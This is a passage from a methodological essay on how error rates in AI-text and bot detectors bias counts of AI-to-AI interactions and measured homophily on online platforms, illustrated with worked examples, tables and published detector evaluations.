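To see how well detectors generalise, Hays and colleagues trained a model on nine of ten collections and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each in turn. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of s and 1 − f, which equals (1 + J)/2. On six of the collections it was between 0.52 and 0.57, so J was between 0.04 and 0.14. On three others it was between 0.77 and 0.84, but those collections had accounts or collection methods in common with the training data.

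Differences in activity may explain some of the failures. A model trained on busy bots and quiet people will do badly where people are busier than bots. Its false positives will then be the busiest people, and misclassifying them causes the most error in a study of interactions.

Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) reject parts of this criticism in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. They argue that it is unfair to compare a general detector with a rule fitted to a single dataset, especially if the rule uses something like Twitter's verification badge, which the dataset's creators had used to label accounts. They also object to testing detectors on the accounts of members of Congress and Nobel laureates, because staff often run such accounts through dedicated software.

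The second objection is weaker than it looks, at least for politicians. Of the 27 whom Botometer had wrongly flagged, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found only one with any sign of automation, a link that copied her Facebook posts to Twitter. The first objection applies to the simple rules but not to the tests on left-out collections. Cresci and colleagues agree that detectors trained on labelled examples generalise poorly, and say others had already shown this. They recommend that researchers check some of the labels by hand after every classification.

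### Text length, language and model

Conditions change in a similar way when researchers use AI-text detectors on conversations. Developers usually tune these detectors on passages of several hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but many replies are only a sentence long. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) cut human-written reviews, news articles and Wikipedia entries to between 10 and 200 tokens. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the 200-token human passages, then applied it to the shorter ones. They also ran a separate test in which they reset the threshold at each length to keep f at 5%, and measured how much AI text the detectors still found.

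| Tokens | Binoculars: f, threshold from 200 tokens | Log-likelihood: f, threshold from 200 tokens | Binoculars: s, threshold reset for each length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 24.0% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.8% | 59.1% |

Binoculars' false positive rate rises in short passages because an average over ten tokens varies more than an average over 200, so more human passages cross a fixed threshold by chance. The log-likelihood detector measures how predictable each token is to a language model. Its average score falls sharply in short passages, presumably because the model has little context for the opening words. As a result, fewer human passages reach the threshold, but the detector also misses more AI passages.

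Resetting the threshold does not make a count of short exchanges reliable. With s = 0.105, f = 0.05 and 2% of endpoints AI, Binoculars would flag about 2,600 pairs per million as AI–AI under random mixing, and only four of those would be real. The passages were also just shortened articles and reviews. Real replies depend on the message they answer, and their error rates could be higher or lower.

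Other detectors respond differently to short text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), RADAR flagged 61% of 50-word human texts. Fast-DetectGPT kept its false positive rate at 1%, but its sensitivity fell from 72% to 32%. Binoculars was stable at every length, contrary to what Janga and Zhan found. The kind of text may partly explain the difference. In Janga and Zhan's data, a single log-likelihood threshold flagged 13.2% of 50-token Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages.

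Sensitivity can also depend on which model wrote the text. At 200 tokens, the log-likelihood detector found 61% of passages by Llama 3.1 8B but only 11.5% of passages by Mistral 7B, both small open models. Squaring these rates gives the share of AI–AI exchanges detected, which is 37% for Llama and 1.3% for Mistral. The same number of exchanges would therefore look 28 times as common on a platform of Llama agents as on one of Mistral agents.

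For English written by non-native speakers, the false positive rate can depend heavily on the choice of detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 openly available detectors with their standard settings on academic manuscripts from an editing service. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, false positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector based on word ranks. RADAR flagged 88% and Fast-DetectGPT 25%. A detector that flags every human text probably has the wrong threshold for such material, but a researcher who used its standard settings would still get these errors.

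The two commercial detectors in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* did better, with no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who took an English test.

Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold to give 1% false positives on benchmark texts. On real web pages from before 2022, the detector flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. For two human-written bilingual pages, the chance of a false AI–AI pair would be 8%, compared with 0.01% at the benchmark rate. Sensitivity is also lower for text in other languages. On a benchmark of such text, Open Pangram detected 36% of the AI-written passages, and the commercial version, Pangram 4, detected 71%. At that rate, Pangram 4 would miss about half of the AI–AI pairs.

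### How low the false positive rate must be

Defenders of detection can reply that many of these tools are old or free, and that recent commercial ones produce very few false positives. Substantial evidence supports this. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from before 2022. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) cites a false positive rate of 0.04% and a miss rate of 0.14% for Pangram 3.3.

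Whether such rates are low enough depends on how rare AI endpoints are. Under random mixing, the share of counted pairs that are real is (s·q/m)². With s = 0.90, setting this share to 50% or 90% gives the highest f a researcher can tolerate in each case.

| AI share of endpoints (q) | True AI–AI pairs per million | Highest f for half of counted pairs to be real | Highest f for 90% to be real |
|---|---|---|---|
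| 10% | 10,000 | 4.1% | 0.54% |
| 2% | 400 | 0.76% | 0.10% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 0.19% | 0.024% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.037% | 0.005% |

For 90% of the counted pairs to be real, f must be no more than about a twentieth of q. At q = 2% and f = 0.1%, the detector would count 360 pairs per million under random mixing, but only 37 if no AI systems interacted with each other. With the running example's f of 5%, the two counts were nearly equal.

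For at least 90% of the pairs classified as AI-to-AI to be real, a false positive rate of 0.04% would be low enough at a prevalence of 2% but not at 0.5%. That rate would also have to hold for the messages being classified, and the published tests mostly use longer text. The web pages in those tests had at least 500 characters, and the admissions essays had 250 to 500 words.

The false positive rate also depends on which labels the researcher counts as AI. On the pre-ChatGPT admissions essays, counting "mixed" as AI raised Pangram's rate from 0.1% or less to between 1.4% and 2.8%. Desai and colleagues found that the newer Pangram 4.1 misclassified 4% of documents in which a person had written up an AI system's ideas. People who converse with AI systems may well write text like this.

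Commercial detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared an older version of Pangram with GPTZero, another commercial detector, on 1,000 articles, of which Pangram labelled 500 AI and 500 human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second AI or mixed. At least one detector was wrong about each of these 118 articles, but the comparison cannot show which.

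Small tests cannot rule out a false positive rate, f, high enough to inflate the measured AI–AI rate when prevalence is low. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts. A detector with an f of 1.5% would have about a 5% chance of doing as well. At a prevalence of 2%, the measured AI–AI rate would then be three times the true rate, even if the detector missed nothing. Ruling out an f above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 human texts with no false positives. These texts should come from about as many different people, because several texts by one author may only repeat the same result.

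## Errors that are correlated within a pair

The three-term formula assumes that misclassifying one party does not make misclassifying the other more likely. But two people in a conversation usually write about the same subject in the same language and respond to each other, so whatever leads the detector to mistake one of them for an AI may well be present in the other's text too. Errors are pair-correlated if they remain associated once both parties' true types are fixed, and ρ denotes this correlation.

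Suppose that both parties are human, and score each label 1 if the detector flags the party and 0 if it does not. Each label has mean f and variance f·(1 − f). The covariance of the two labels is the probability of a double flag minus f², and dividing it by the variance gives ρ. Rearranging,

P(both flagged | human–human) = f² + ρ·f·(1 − f)

If the detector wrongly flags 5% of people as AI (f = 0.05) and its errors within a pair have a correlation of ρ = 0.2, it flags both people in a human pair with probability 0.0025 + 0.0095 = 0.012. This is nearly five times the 0.0025 expected if the errors were independent. When the detector flags one of the two people, the probability that it also flags the other is 24%, compared with 5% for independent errors.

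One can picture ρ as the share of human–human interactions in which a single draw decides both labels, so one mistake is enough to produce a false AI–AI pair. In the rest, the detector draws separately for each person. If that share is one in five, the probability of a double flag is 0.2·f + 0.8·f², which is the same formula with ρ = 0.2.

In the running example (s = 0.90, f = 0.05, q = 0.02, random mixing), this correlation triples the count per million interactions.

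| Pair type | Counted, independent errors | Counted, ρ = 0.2 between two humans |
|---|---|---|
| AI–AI | 324 | 324 |
| Mixed | 1,764 | 1,764 |
| Human–human | 2,401 | 11,525 |
| Total | 4,489 | 13,613 |

The measured rate is now 0.0136, or 34 times the true rate of 0.0004, and only 2.4% of the counted pairs are real.

Errors in the other two pair types can also be correlated, but positive correlation can raise the count by at most 232 pairs per million. In a mixed pair, the detector can't flag both parties more often than it flags the human, so the probability of flagging both can rise only from 0.045 to 0.05. For two AI systems, it can rise from 0.81 to 0.90. Negative correlation could have a larger effect on mixed pairs. If the detector never flagged the human when it had flagged the AI, all 1,764 false pairs of this type would disappear.

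Correlation increases the probability of a double false positive by a larger factor when the detector is more accurate. When f is small, f² is tiny and this probability is close to ρ·f. The next table gives the number of double false positives per million human–human interactions.

| f | Independent errors | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 3,450 | 12,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 298 | 2,080 |
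| 0.1% | 1 | 21 | 201 |

Reducing f from 5% to 0.1% divides the number of double false positives by 2,500 if errors are independent, but only by about 60 if ρ = 0.2. With f = 0.1% and the running example's other values, the detector counts 360 AI–AI pairs per million if errors are independent and 552 if ρ = 0.2, compared with a true count of 400. If errors are correlated, f must therefore be lower than the limits calculated earlier for half or 90% of counted pairs to be real.

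Tests on single texts cannot reveal correlated errors, because s and f do not depend on ρ. A researcher has to run the detector on pairs of human texts, such as conversations from before late 2022. In 10,000 such pairs, a detector with f = 0.05 would flag both parties about 25 times if its errors were independent and about 120 times if ρ were 0.2.

Errors that look nearly independent may still be correlated enough to bias the measured AI-to-AI rate. In the admissions essays from before ChatGPT, Pangram flagged at least one essay by 11.9% of applicants, compared with about 13% expected if errors were independent. A ρ of 0.13 between essays by the same applicant would explain that gap, but so would small differences in how many essays each applicant submitted, even if ρ were zero. At Pangram's 2.8% false positive rate, a ρ of 0.13 between two people in a conversation would produce more than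 five times as many double false positives as independent errors would.

### Uneven error rates are enough

The labels need not influence each other at all. Suppose that 10% of human–human interactions take place in a community whose writing often looks machine-made, where f = 0.41, and that f = 0.01 everywhere else. The average is still 0.05. Suppose too that within each community the errors are independent. The overall chance of a double false positive is then

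0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.0169

The mean of f² across interactions is 0.0169, nearly seven times the 0.0025 obtained by squaring the mean of f. The difference, 0.0144, is the variance of f across interactions. Dividing it by f·(1 − f), with f at its mean of 0.05, gives ρ = 0.30. If the AI systems in the running example were spread evenly over the communities, the measured AI–AI rate would be 46 times the true rate.

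This effect requires people to interact mainly within their own community. If they chose partners from the whole platform at random, the error rates at the two ends would be unrelated, and the chance that both are wrongly flagged would return to 0.0025. The choice of partners also matters for the 20 very active people in an earlier example, who supplied 30% of human endpoints and were all wrongly flagged. The share of human–human interactions with two flags is 9% if they interact with everyone at random and 30% if they interact only with each other.

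Differences in language alone could produce a sizeable ρ. Open Pangram's false positive rate was 4.5% on English-only web pages and 28.5% on bilingual ones, and in August 2026 these categories made up 35.9% and 25.0% of the pages that Visokay and colleagues studied. If people exchanged texts like these in the same proportions, with both parties always writing in the same category, the average f would be 14.4%. The detector would flag both parties in 3.5% of exchanges, compared with 2.1% if errors were independent, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.11. This is only a rough indication of size because web pages are not conversations.

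Genre can have a similar effect. Janga and Zhan's log-likelihood detector flagged 13.2% of 50-token Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages. If half of all exchanges were in each genre, ρ would be about 0.06, and double false positives would be 1.8 times as common as if the errors were independent.

### Where the correlation comes from

**Shared language and subject.** Many detectors wrongly flag some of the same human-written texts. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes how Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English exam. The average false positive rate was 61.3%, and all seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays. If the detectors had erred independently, they would all have flagged about three at most. Something in the essays must have caused many of the errors, so two people who write this kind of English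 would both be at risk of being flagged. The wording is probably the cause, because the rate fell to 11.6% after the researchers used AI to revise the essays. Newer detectors may not have this weakness, judging by the two commercial ones in the admissions study.

A feature can also mean something different in one community than it does elsewhere. Berry and colleagues give the example of a program that guesses gender from first names and codes every Leslie as a woman. In a community where most Leslies are men, it repeatedly makes the same mistake among people who know each other. A forum whose members like headings and bulleted lists could mislead an AI detector in the same way.

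When a reply quotes the message above it, the detector processes the quoted text in both messages unless the researcher removes the quotation. It may therefore make the same mistake on both.

People and language models also adapt to each other's style. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) measured this across eight languages in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. The models adapted more than the users, who adapted about as much as people do with other people. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) likewise found that models converge on the style of a dialogue they are asked to continue. In mixed interactions, a person who picks up a chatbot's phrases may be easier to mistake for one, which would raise the AI–AI count, while a model that copies a person's style may be harder to detect, which would lower it. Neither study ran a detector,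 so the size of either effect on s and f is unknown.

If one person runs several accounts from the same script or template, a detector that misjudges one will probably misjudge them all. For example, Li's method treats regular posting as a sign of autonomy, so someone on Moltbook who dictated posts for a group of accounts and had a script publish them at fixed intervals could make the whole group look autonomous.

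*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) recorded which X (formerly Twitter) account each Moltbook agent was linked to. Of the 11,874 agents, 2,328 were linked to the handle of Moltbook's creator, who made many of them to maintain and test the site. The next largest handle was linked to four. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 106,916 handles, found that 99.99% were linked to exactly one agent, and concluded that the platform has no coordinated operators of many agents. That conclusion may be too strong, because most of the handles have no followers and nearly all still have the default picture, so one person could hold several without this showing in the data.

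Even the 2,328 agents would add only a modest correlation if everyone on the site interacted at random. They are 20% of the agents, so both parties would belong to the group in about 4% of interactions. If the detector always gave the whole group the same label, ρ would be about 0.04, which at f = 0.05 would raise double false positives by about 70%. But activity on Moltbook is very uneven. The ten agents whose posts attracted the most comments were all linked to this handle, and their posts drew about 15% of all comments in the data.

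Mukherjee and colleagues tested how much such accounts affected another of their results. Posts that several agents had responded to almost simultaneously were 243% more visible than comparable posts. Excluding activity linked to running the site reduced the figure to 105%.

Repeated contact also magnifies the error when a detector misclassifies both members of a pair. Two Moltbook agents exchanged 260 direct replies, the most of any pair. If a detector that labels accounts got both agents wrong, it would add 260 false interactions to the count.

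Researchers often use human annotators to check or replace a detector, but annotators who see the whole conversation can also make correlated errors. An annotator who decides that one party is a bot may read the other party's messages with more suspicion, or with less if the annotator assumes that one of the two must be a person. The evidence for such effects comes from medicine. *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings*, a European review of research on pesticides and health, warns that interviewers who know whether someone was exposed to a substance may question that person differently about illness. Assigning each party to a different annotator, who sees only that party's messages, would remove this source of correlation, but it would also hide useful evidence, such as a reply that arrives two seconds after a long message.

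Many bot detectors judge an account partly by the accounts it interacts with. They often use graph neural networks, which combine information about each account with information about its neighbours. According to *Graph as a feature* (2024), several studies have pointed out that this method relies on a strong assumption of homophily, the tendency of connected accounts to be alike.

In an extreme case, two people interact only with each other, and the detector flags an account if the average of its own suspicion score and its neighbour's exceeds a threshold. Both accounts have the same average, so they always get the same label and their errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). Real accounts have many neighbours, which weakens this correlation but does not remove it.

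*What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (2022) found that these networks' stated confidence was more accurate for accounts whose neighbours had the same predicted label. The finding applies to graphs in which similar accounts tend to be connected. It is less reassuring for a count of AI–AI interactions, because a mistake about one account may affect the other's label and make the two agree. The detector is likely to do worse on mixed interactions, where the neighbour's type is misleading.

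### Two meanings of "correlated errors"

In the ρ formula, similar errors within a pair make the AI–AI count too high. By contrast, *Estimating Homophily in Social Networks Using Dyadic Predictions* (Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, 2021) found that homophily comes out too low if a model makes similar errors about connected people. Both results are correct, because "error" means something different in each.

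Let Y be a party's true label, 1 for AI and 0 for human, and let Ŷ be the predicted value, which may be a label or a probability. The residual is e = Y − Ŷ. For parties i and j, multiplying the two predictions gives

Ŷᵢ·Ŷⱼ = Yᵢ·Yⱼ − Ŷᵢ·eⱼ − Ŷⱼ·eᵢ − eᵢ·eⱼ

Averaged over all interactions, the left side is the estimated AI–AI rate, Yᵢ·Yⱼ is the true rate, and the remaining three terms are the bias. Berry and colleagues also divide each product by the party's number of neighbours, because they average homophily over people, but the algebra is the same.

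If connected parties tend to have residuals of the same sign, eᵢ·eⱼ is positive on average and the last term lowers the estimate. Whether the estimate ends up too low depends on the other two terms. Two small examples have the same residual correlation but opposite biases.

In the first example, half of the interactions are AI–AI and half are human–human. The model's inputs contain no useful information, so it gives every party a 50% probability of being an AI. Each AI has a residual of +0.5 and each human −0.5. Partners are always of the same type, so the product of their residuals is +0.25. The model estimates an AI–AI rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, half the true rate.

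The second example has 20 interactions, all between humans. The detector flags both parties in one of them and nobody in the rest, so f is 0.05. The two flagged people have residuals of −1 and everyone else has 0.

| | True AI–AI rate | −Ŷᵢ·eⱼ | −Ŷⱼ·eᵢ | −eᵢ·eⱼ | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative model, complete segregation | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shared false positives, no AI | 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

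The two parties' residuals have a correlation of exactly 1 in both examples, but only the second example has pair-correlated errors. In the first, the uninformative model treats all parties alike, so its errors do not vary once the parties' true types are fixed. Its residuals are correlated because the partners' true types are correlated and the model does not predict them. In the second example, everyone has the same true type, so the correlation can only come from the detector's mistakes.

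Residuals can contain both kinds of correlation at once. With a detector that gives yes/no labels, the average residual is 1 − s for AI systems and −f for humans. These differ by 1 − J, where J = s − f. If one party's errors do not depend on the other's true type, it follows that

covariance of residuals = (1 − J)² × covariance of true types + covariance of errors given the true types

The first part comes from real homophily that the detector only partly captures, and the second from errors that are correlated within a pair. In the main simulations by Berry and colleagues, links depend on people's true types and the predictor carries no other information about who connects with whom, so only the first part is present and the estimates are too low. Their Leslie example shows the second part, since two men named Leslie who know each other are wrongly counted as a tie between women, which raises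 the count of such ties.

Readers told that a detector's errors are "positively correlated" cannot tell whether the count is too high or too low unless they know whether the errors are residuals or mistakes given the true type. A researcher with labelled pairs can check by calculating the correlation separately within human–human interactions. True type is constant there, so unpredicted homophily cannot contribute to the correlation.

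### Differential and dependent misclassification

Epidemiologists study whether an exposure, such as taking a drug, is associated with an outcome, such as a heart attack, when the records of both may be wrong. They have separate names for the ways errors in the two records can be related. The same names can be used for interactions, with the types of the two endpoints in place of exposure and outcome.

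Penning de Vries, van Smeden and Groenwold (2020), in *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications*, distinguish differential from dependent misclassification. Misclassification is differential if the error rates for one variable depend on the true value of the other. It is dependent if the two recorded values are still associated once both true values are fixed. A detector that flags people more often when they are talking to an AI makes differential errors. Errors that are correlated within a pair are dependent. Either kind of error can occur without the other.

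In the running example, suppose the detector flags 5% of people who interact with people but 15% of those who interact with an AI. The table gives the AI–AI count per million with and without each problem, and the true count is 400.

| | Errors independent given both types | ρ = 0.2 between two humans |
|---|---|---|
| Non-differential: f = 5% with any partner | 4,489 | 13,613 |
| Differential: f = 15% with an AI partner | 8,017 | 17,141 |

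The differential errors nearly double the original count, but they would be hard to notice in an ordinary test. Only 2% of human endpoints face an AI, so the overall false positive rate rises only from 5% to 5.2%.

Epidemiologists often expect non-differential errors to bias an association "towards the null", making it look weaker than it is. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, which the European Food Safety Authority uses in its assessments, says this usually happens, with some exceptions. Penning de Vries and colleagues stress that it isn't generally true without further conditions. Dependent errors are one reason the rule can fail. *Work-life conflict and associations with work- and nonwork-related factors*, a Swiss survey, notes that people who over-report both their conflicts and their health problems could create an association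 where none exists. The rule also concerns only the association between two variables, not how often both are present. In the running example, the AI–AI count is 11 times too high even though the errors are neither differential nor dependent.

Errors that are both differential and dependent can even reverse a finding. Penning de Vries and colleagues used data on 33,007 heart attack patients in which statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drug, were associated with a lower risk of another attack. The odds ratio was 0.573, where 1 means no association. After they added invented errors of this kind, the odds ratio rose to 1.120, as if the drugs were harmful. Correcting the outcome alone brought it down only to 0.934. A researcher who verifies who wrote the posts but trusts the detector on the replies could have a similar problem.

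The Swiss survey suggests taking the two variables from different sources, so that they are less likely to share errors. For AI–AI counts, this could mean running one detector on the first party and a different one on the second. Visokay and colleagues' data offer some support. Open Pangram and Binoculars both flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, close to the 5,422 expected if their false positives were independent. If two detectors err independently on the same page, they will probably also err independently when each is run on a different page.

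The detectors' misses were less independent, with a correlation of 0.27 on one benchmark of AI-written text. On the same benchmark, the correlation was 0.43 between Pangram 4 and Open Pangram, which come from the same developer. A second detector must also be able to recognise AI text, since even random labels would have errors independent of Open Pangram's. Binoculars' estimated J on real web pages was between −0.06 and 0.04, depending on the kind of page, so its labels were almost useless there.

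What else the researcher holds fixed also affects whether errors count as dependent. Penning de Vries and colleagues define both terms relative to a set of known characteristics, such as a patient's age. In the example with false positive rates of 41% and 1%, errors are independent within each community and dependent only when the communities are combined. A researcher who knew which community each interaction belonged to could apply the three-term formula to each community separately.

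In practice, some of the relevant characteristics will be missing. Visokay and colleagues let Open Pangram's false positive rate vary with a page's language, length, type of web address and position in the network of links. They did not let it vary by site, although false positives clustered by site. Two pages built from the same template could therefore share errors that the model treats as independent.

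## Hidden and false homophily, and other network measures

Researchers often ask whether a measured rate of AI–AI interaction is higher than expected by chance. An excess could mean that AI systems form their own groups. Detector errors affect both the measured rate and the rate expected by chance, so they can hide a real excess or create a false one.

### Three measures and what each treats as chance

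Assortativity, r, is the correlation between the true types of the two parties to an interaction, with AI scored as 1 and human as 0. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines it for any number of types. He takes the share of links that join two parties of the same type, subtracts the share expected under random mixing, and divides by the largest value this difference could have. The two definitions give the same number, as *Interior--Boundary Assortativity Profiles on Networks and Applications to SIS Epidemic Dynamics* (2026) sets out. With only two types, they reduce to

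r = (e_AA − q²)/(q·(1 − q))

The chance baseline is q², and q is calculated over endpoints, so an account that takes part in many interactions has a large effect on it. Random mixing gives r = 0, and complete segregation gives r = 1.

Coleman's index compares w, the share of AI parties' interactions that go to other AIs (e_AA/q), with a baseline. In the version Berry and colleagues used in 2018, the baseline is p, the AI share of accounts. The index is (w − p)/(1 − p) when w is above p and (w − p)/p when it is below. Replacing p with q in the first expression gives r, so for a positive excess the two measures differ only in whether the baseline is the AI share of accounts or of endpoints.

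That difference can reverse the result. In the network of four accounts described earlier, the two AI systems are half of the accounts but only a quarter of the endpoints, and 40% of their interactions are with each other. Assortativity is +0.2 because 40% is more than a quarter, and Coleman's index is −0.2 because 40% is less than half. Assortativity takes the AI systems' low activity as given, while Coleman's index treats it as part of the pattern.

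The odds ratio, which also appears in work on AI-assisted peer review, comes from a two-by-two table with one party's type in the rows and the other's in the columns. It divides the odds that an AI's partner is an AI by the odds that a human's partner is an AI:

odds ratio = 4·e_AA·e_HH/e_AH²

In the four-account network, AI endpoints connect to another AI four times and to a human six times, while human endpoints connect to an AI six times and to another human 24 times. The odds ratio is therefore (4/6)/(6/24), or about 2.7, compared with 1 under random mixing. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) describes a related measure that uses as its baseline the probability that any two accounts are linked.

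When one group is small, assortativity can be close to zero even if the odds ratio indicates strong homophily. Karimi and Oliveira (2022), in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, generated random networks in which two accounts of the same type connect with a probability proportional to h, and two of different types with a probability proportional to 1 − h. With h = 0.8, assortativity is 0.6 for groups of equal size. By their formula, it falls to 0.28 when the minority is 10% of accounts and 0.07 when it is 2%. The odds ratio is (0.8/0.2)², or 16, at every size. In their GitHub data, where 6% of developers were women, assortativity by gender was 0.04, but the same link counts give an odds ratio of 1.8.

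Karimi and Oliveira regard this shrinkage as a flaw and propose an adjusted measure, which divides each share of links by the sizes of the groups it joins. But the shrinkage also reflects how little contact members of a small minority have with each other. With a 2% minority and h = 0.8, only 7.5% of the minority's links stay within the group, because there are so few other members to meet. Assortativity is therefore better for measuring how much AI systems are exposed to each other, while the odds ratio is better for measuring how strongly they tend towards each other when they have the chance.

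Assortativity also shows avoidance poorly. If AI systems never interact with each other, r is −q/(1 − q), which is only −0.02 when AI is 2% of endpoints. Newman defends this property because a randomly mixed network with a small minority already has almost no links within the minority. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (2024) considers it a defect that assortativity has no fixed value for complete avoidance. Coleman's index is always −1 in that case.

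### How independent errors hide homophily

Suppose that errors are independent and that s and f are the same everywhere. A party is then flagged with probability f + J·Y, where Y is 1 for an AI and 0 for a human. Since only the J·Y part varies with type, the covariance between the two parties' labels is J² times the covariance between their true types, which is r·q·(1 − q). The variance of one label is m·(1 − m). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the measured assortativity:

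r* = J²·r·q(1 − q)/[m(1 − m)]

The factor that multiplies r is the squared correlation between a party's label and its true type, so it cannot exceed 1. Errors of this kind always pull assortativity towards zero and never change its sign.

With r = 0.3 in the running example (s = 0.90, f = 0.05, q = 0.02), the true AI–AI rate is 0.0004 + 0.3 × 0.0196 = 0.00628. The detector's J² is 0.7225 and m is 0.067, so the factor is 0.227 and r* is 0.068.

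| | True | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| AI–AI interactions per million | 6,280 | 8,737 |
| Number expected under random mixing | 400 | 4,489 |
| Excess over random mixing | 5,880 | 4,248 |
| Assortativity | 0.30 | 0.068 |
| Odds ratio | 32 | 2.3 |

In the same data, the measured AI–AI rate is 39% too high, and most of the homophily is missed. Both errors occur because false positives fall on people regardless of whom they are talking to. These false positives raise the number of AI–AI pairs expected by chance 11-fold, while the excess over chance shrinks to J² times its true value. A researcher would report that AI–AI contact is about twice as common as chance predicts, when it is almost 16 times as common. Even if the AI systems interacted only with each other, r* would not exceed 0.227.

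Modularity, a common measure of how strongly a network divides into groups, is the numerator in Newman's definition of assortativity. When the groups are AI and human parties, misclassification therefore multiplies modularity by exactly J², however rare AI is. Assortativity shrinks more because its denominator also grows.

False positives cause most of the reduction in r* here. Raising s from 0.90 to 1 would increase r* only from 0.068 to 0.083, while cutting f from 5% to 1% would increase it to 0.17, and eliminating false positives would increase it to 0.27.

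The loss also depends on how common AI is. In the next table, only the AI share changes; the detector is the same and the true assortativity is still 0.3.

| AI share of endpoints | Measured assortativity | Measured count as a multiple of the true count |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| 2% | 0.068 | 1.39 |
| 0.5% | 0.021 | 2.65 |
| 0.1% | 0.0045 | 9.3 |

At a 10% share the count is almost exactly right, yet the detector still misses nearly half of the homophily. If AI grew from 0.5% to 10% of a platform's endpoints and its mixing did not change, measured assortativity would rise eightfold, as if AI systems had become more likely to interact with each other. A change in group size alone can produce a smaller misleading rise. Karimi and Oliveira found that assortativity by gender among computer science coauthors rose from 0.06 in 1980 to 0.10 in 2010. Over the same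 period, the minority's share nearly doubled, from 11% to 21%, and their adjusted measure changed little, from 0.16 to 0.14.

Misclassification hides avoidance in the same way. If the AI systems in the running example dealt only with people, and AI made up 2% of both accounts and endpoints, Coleman's index would be −1. The detector would count 4,200 AI–AI pairs per million against an expected 4,489, for a measured index of −0.06. The effect also occurs with larger groups and stronger homophily. In simulations with a 20% minority, Berry and colleagues found that misclassification removed most of a true index of 0.42.

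### How errors create homophily

If AI and human parties mix at random, r is zero and the attenuation formula gives r* = 0 for any s and f. This holds even if the two roles in an interaction have different error rates, as authors and reviewers of code do, because the product of two J values then replaces J² and is still multiplied by zero. Independent, uniform errors therefore cannot produce a measured excess when there is no true excess.

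Errors that are correlated within pairs can create false homophily. If false positives for the two humans in a pair have correlation ρ, they add e_HH·ρ·f·(1 − f) to the covariance of the labels. With random mixing and ρ = 0.2, the detector counts 13,613 AI–AI pairs per million, compared with the 4,489 expected from its flagged share, and r* is about 0.15. That is more than twice the 0.068 measured on a platform with real homophily of 0.3 and independent errors, so a researcher comparing the two platforms would rank them in the wrong order.

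The next table shows several ways in which the running detector can report homophily when AI systems mix entirely at random.

| Detector's errors | Measured assortativity when r = 0 |
|---|---|
| Independent, with f = 5% everywhere | 0 |
| f = 15% for people whose partner is an AI, 5% for others | 0.05 |
| ρ = 0.2 between two humans | 0.15 |
| f = 41% in a community with a tenth of human interactions, 1% elsewhere | 0.22 |

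A ρ of only 0.09 produces the same label assortativity, 0.068, as real homophily of 0.3. The earlier rough estimates of ρ from differences in genre and language were 0.06 and 0.11, so correlations of this size are quite possible. On a forum with no AI, every flag is a false positive and r* equals ρ, so the labels in conversations from before late 2022 should have zero assortativity if ρ is zero.

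An index based on accounts can be wrong even without correlated errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the detector wrongly flags the 20 busiest, who supply 30% of the endpoints. If everyone interacts at random, 30% of the flagged accounts' contacts are with other flagged accounts, which make up only 2% of all accounts. Coleman's index is then 0.29, even though the platform has no AI and no homophily. Assortativity, which counts endpoints, is correctly zero.

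Ordinary accuracy measures are a poor guide to these problems. In simulations published in 2020, Berry and colleagues built networks of 4,000 people with a few highly connected hubs, labelled about 800 people correctly, trained several models to predict everyone's group, and repeated this 500 times. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random member of the group a higher score than a random non-member. Three models had AUCs between 0.846 and 0.853, but their average bias in estimating homophily ranged from 0.8% to 17.6%. The most biased of the three used no information about network position and underestimated homophily. In another scenario, where a person's group depended on their neighbours' traits in a different way, the same kind of model overestimated homophily by 9% to 11%.

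### From an excess to a preference

When a study finds that AI systems interact with each other more than chance predicts, readers may conclude that the systems seek each other out. The full inference is as follows.

1. The detector flags both parties in more interactions than its flagged share predicts (t_AA is greater than m²).
2. Detector errors did not produce this difference, so the true rate e_AA is greater than q².
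3. Without any preference, AI systems would have interacted with each other at the rate q².
4. Any interactions beyond that rate occur because AI systems choose partners for being AI.
5. Therefore AI systems seek each other out.

The measured excess is the easiest part to establish, but researchers can still overstate its certainty. Newman estimates the standard error of the assortativity coefficient, r, by removing each link in turn and recalculating r. For the race of sexual partners in San Francisco, this gave a standard error of 0.014 on an r of 0.621. When a detector labels accounts, this method understates the uncertainty because it treats every link as an independent observation, so researchers should resample accounts instead.

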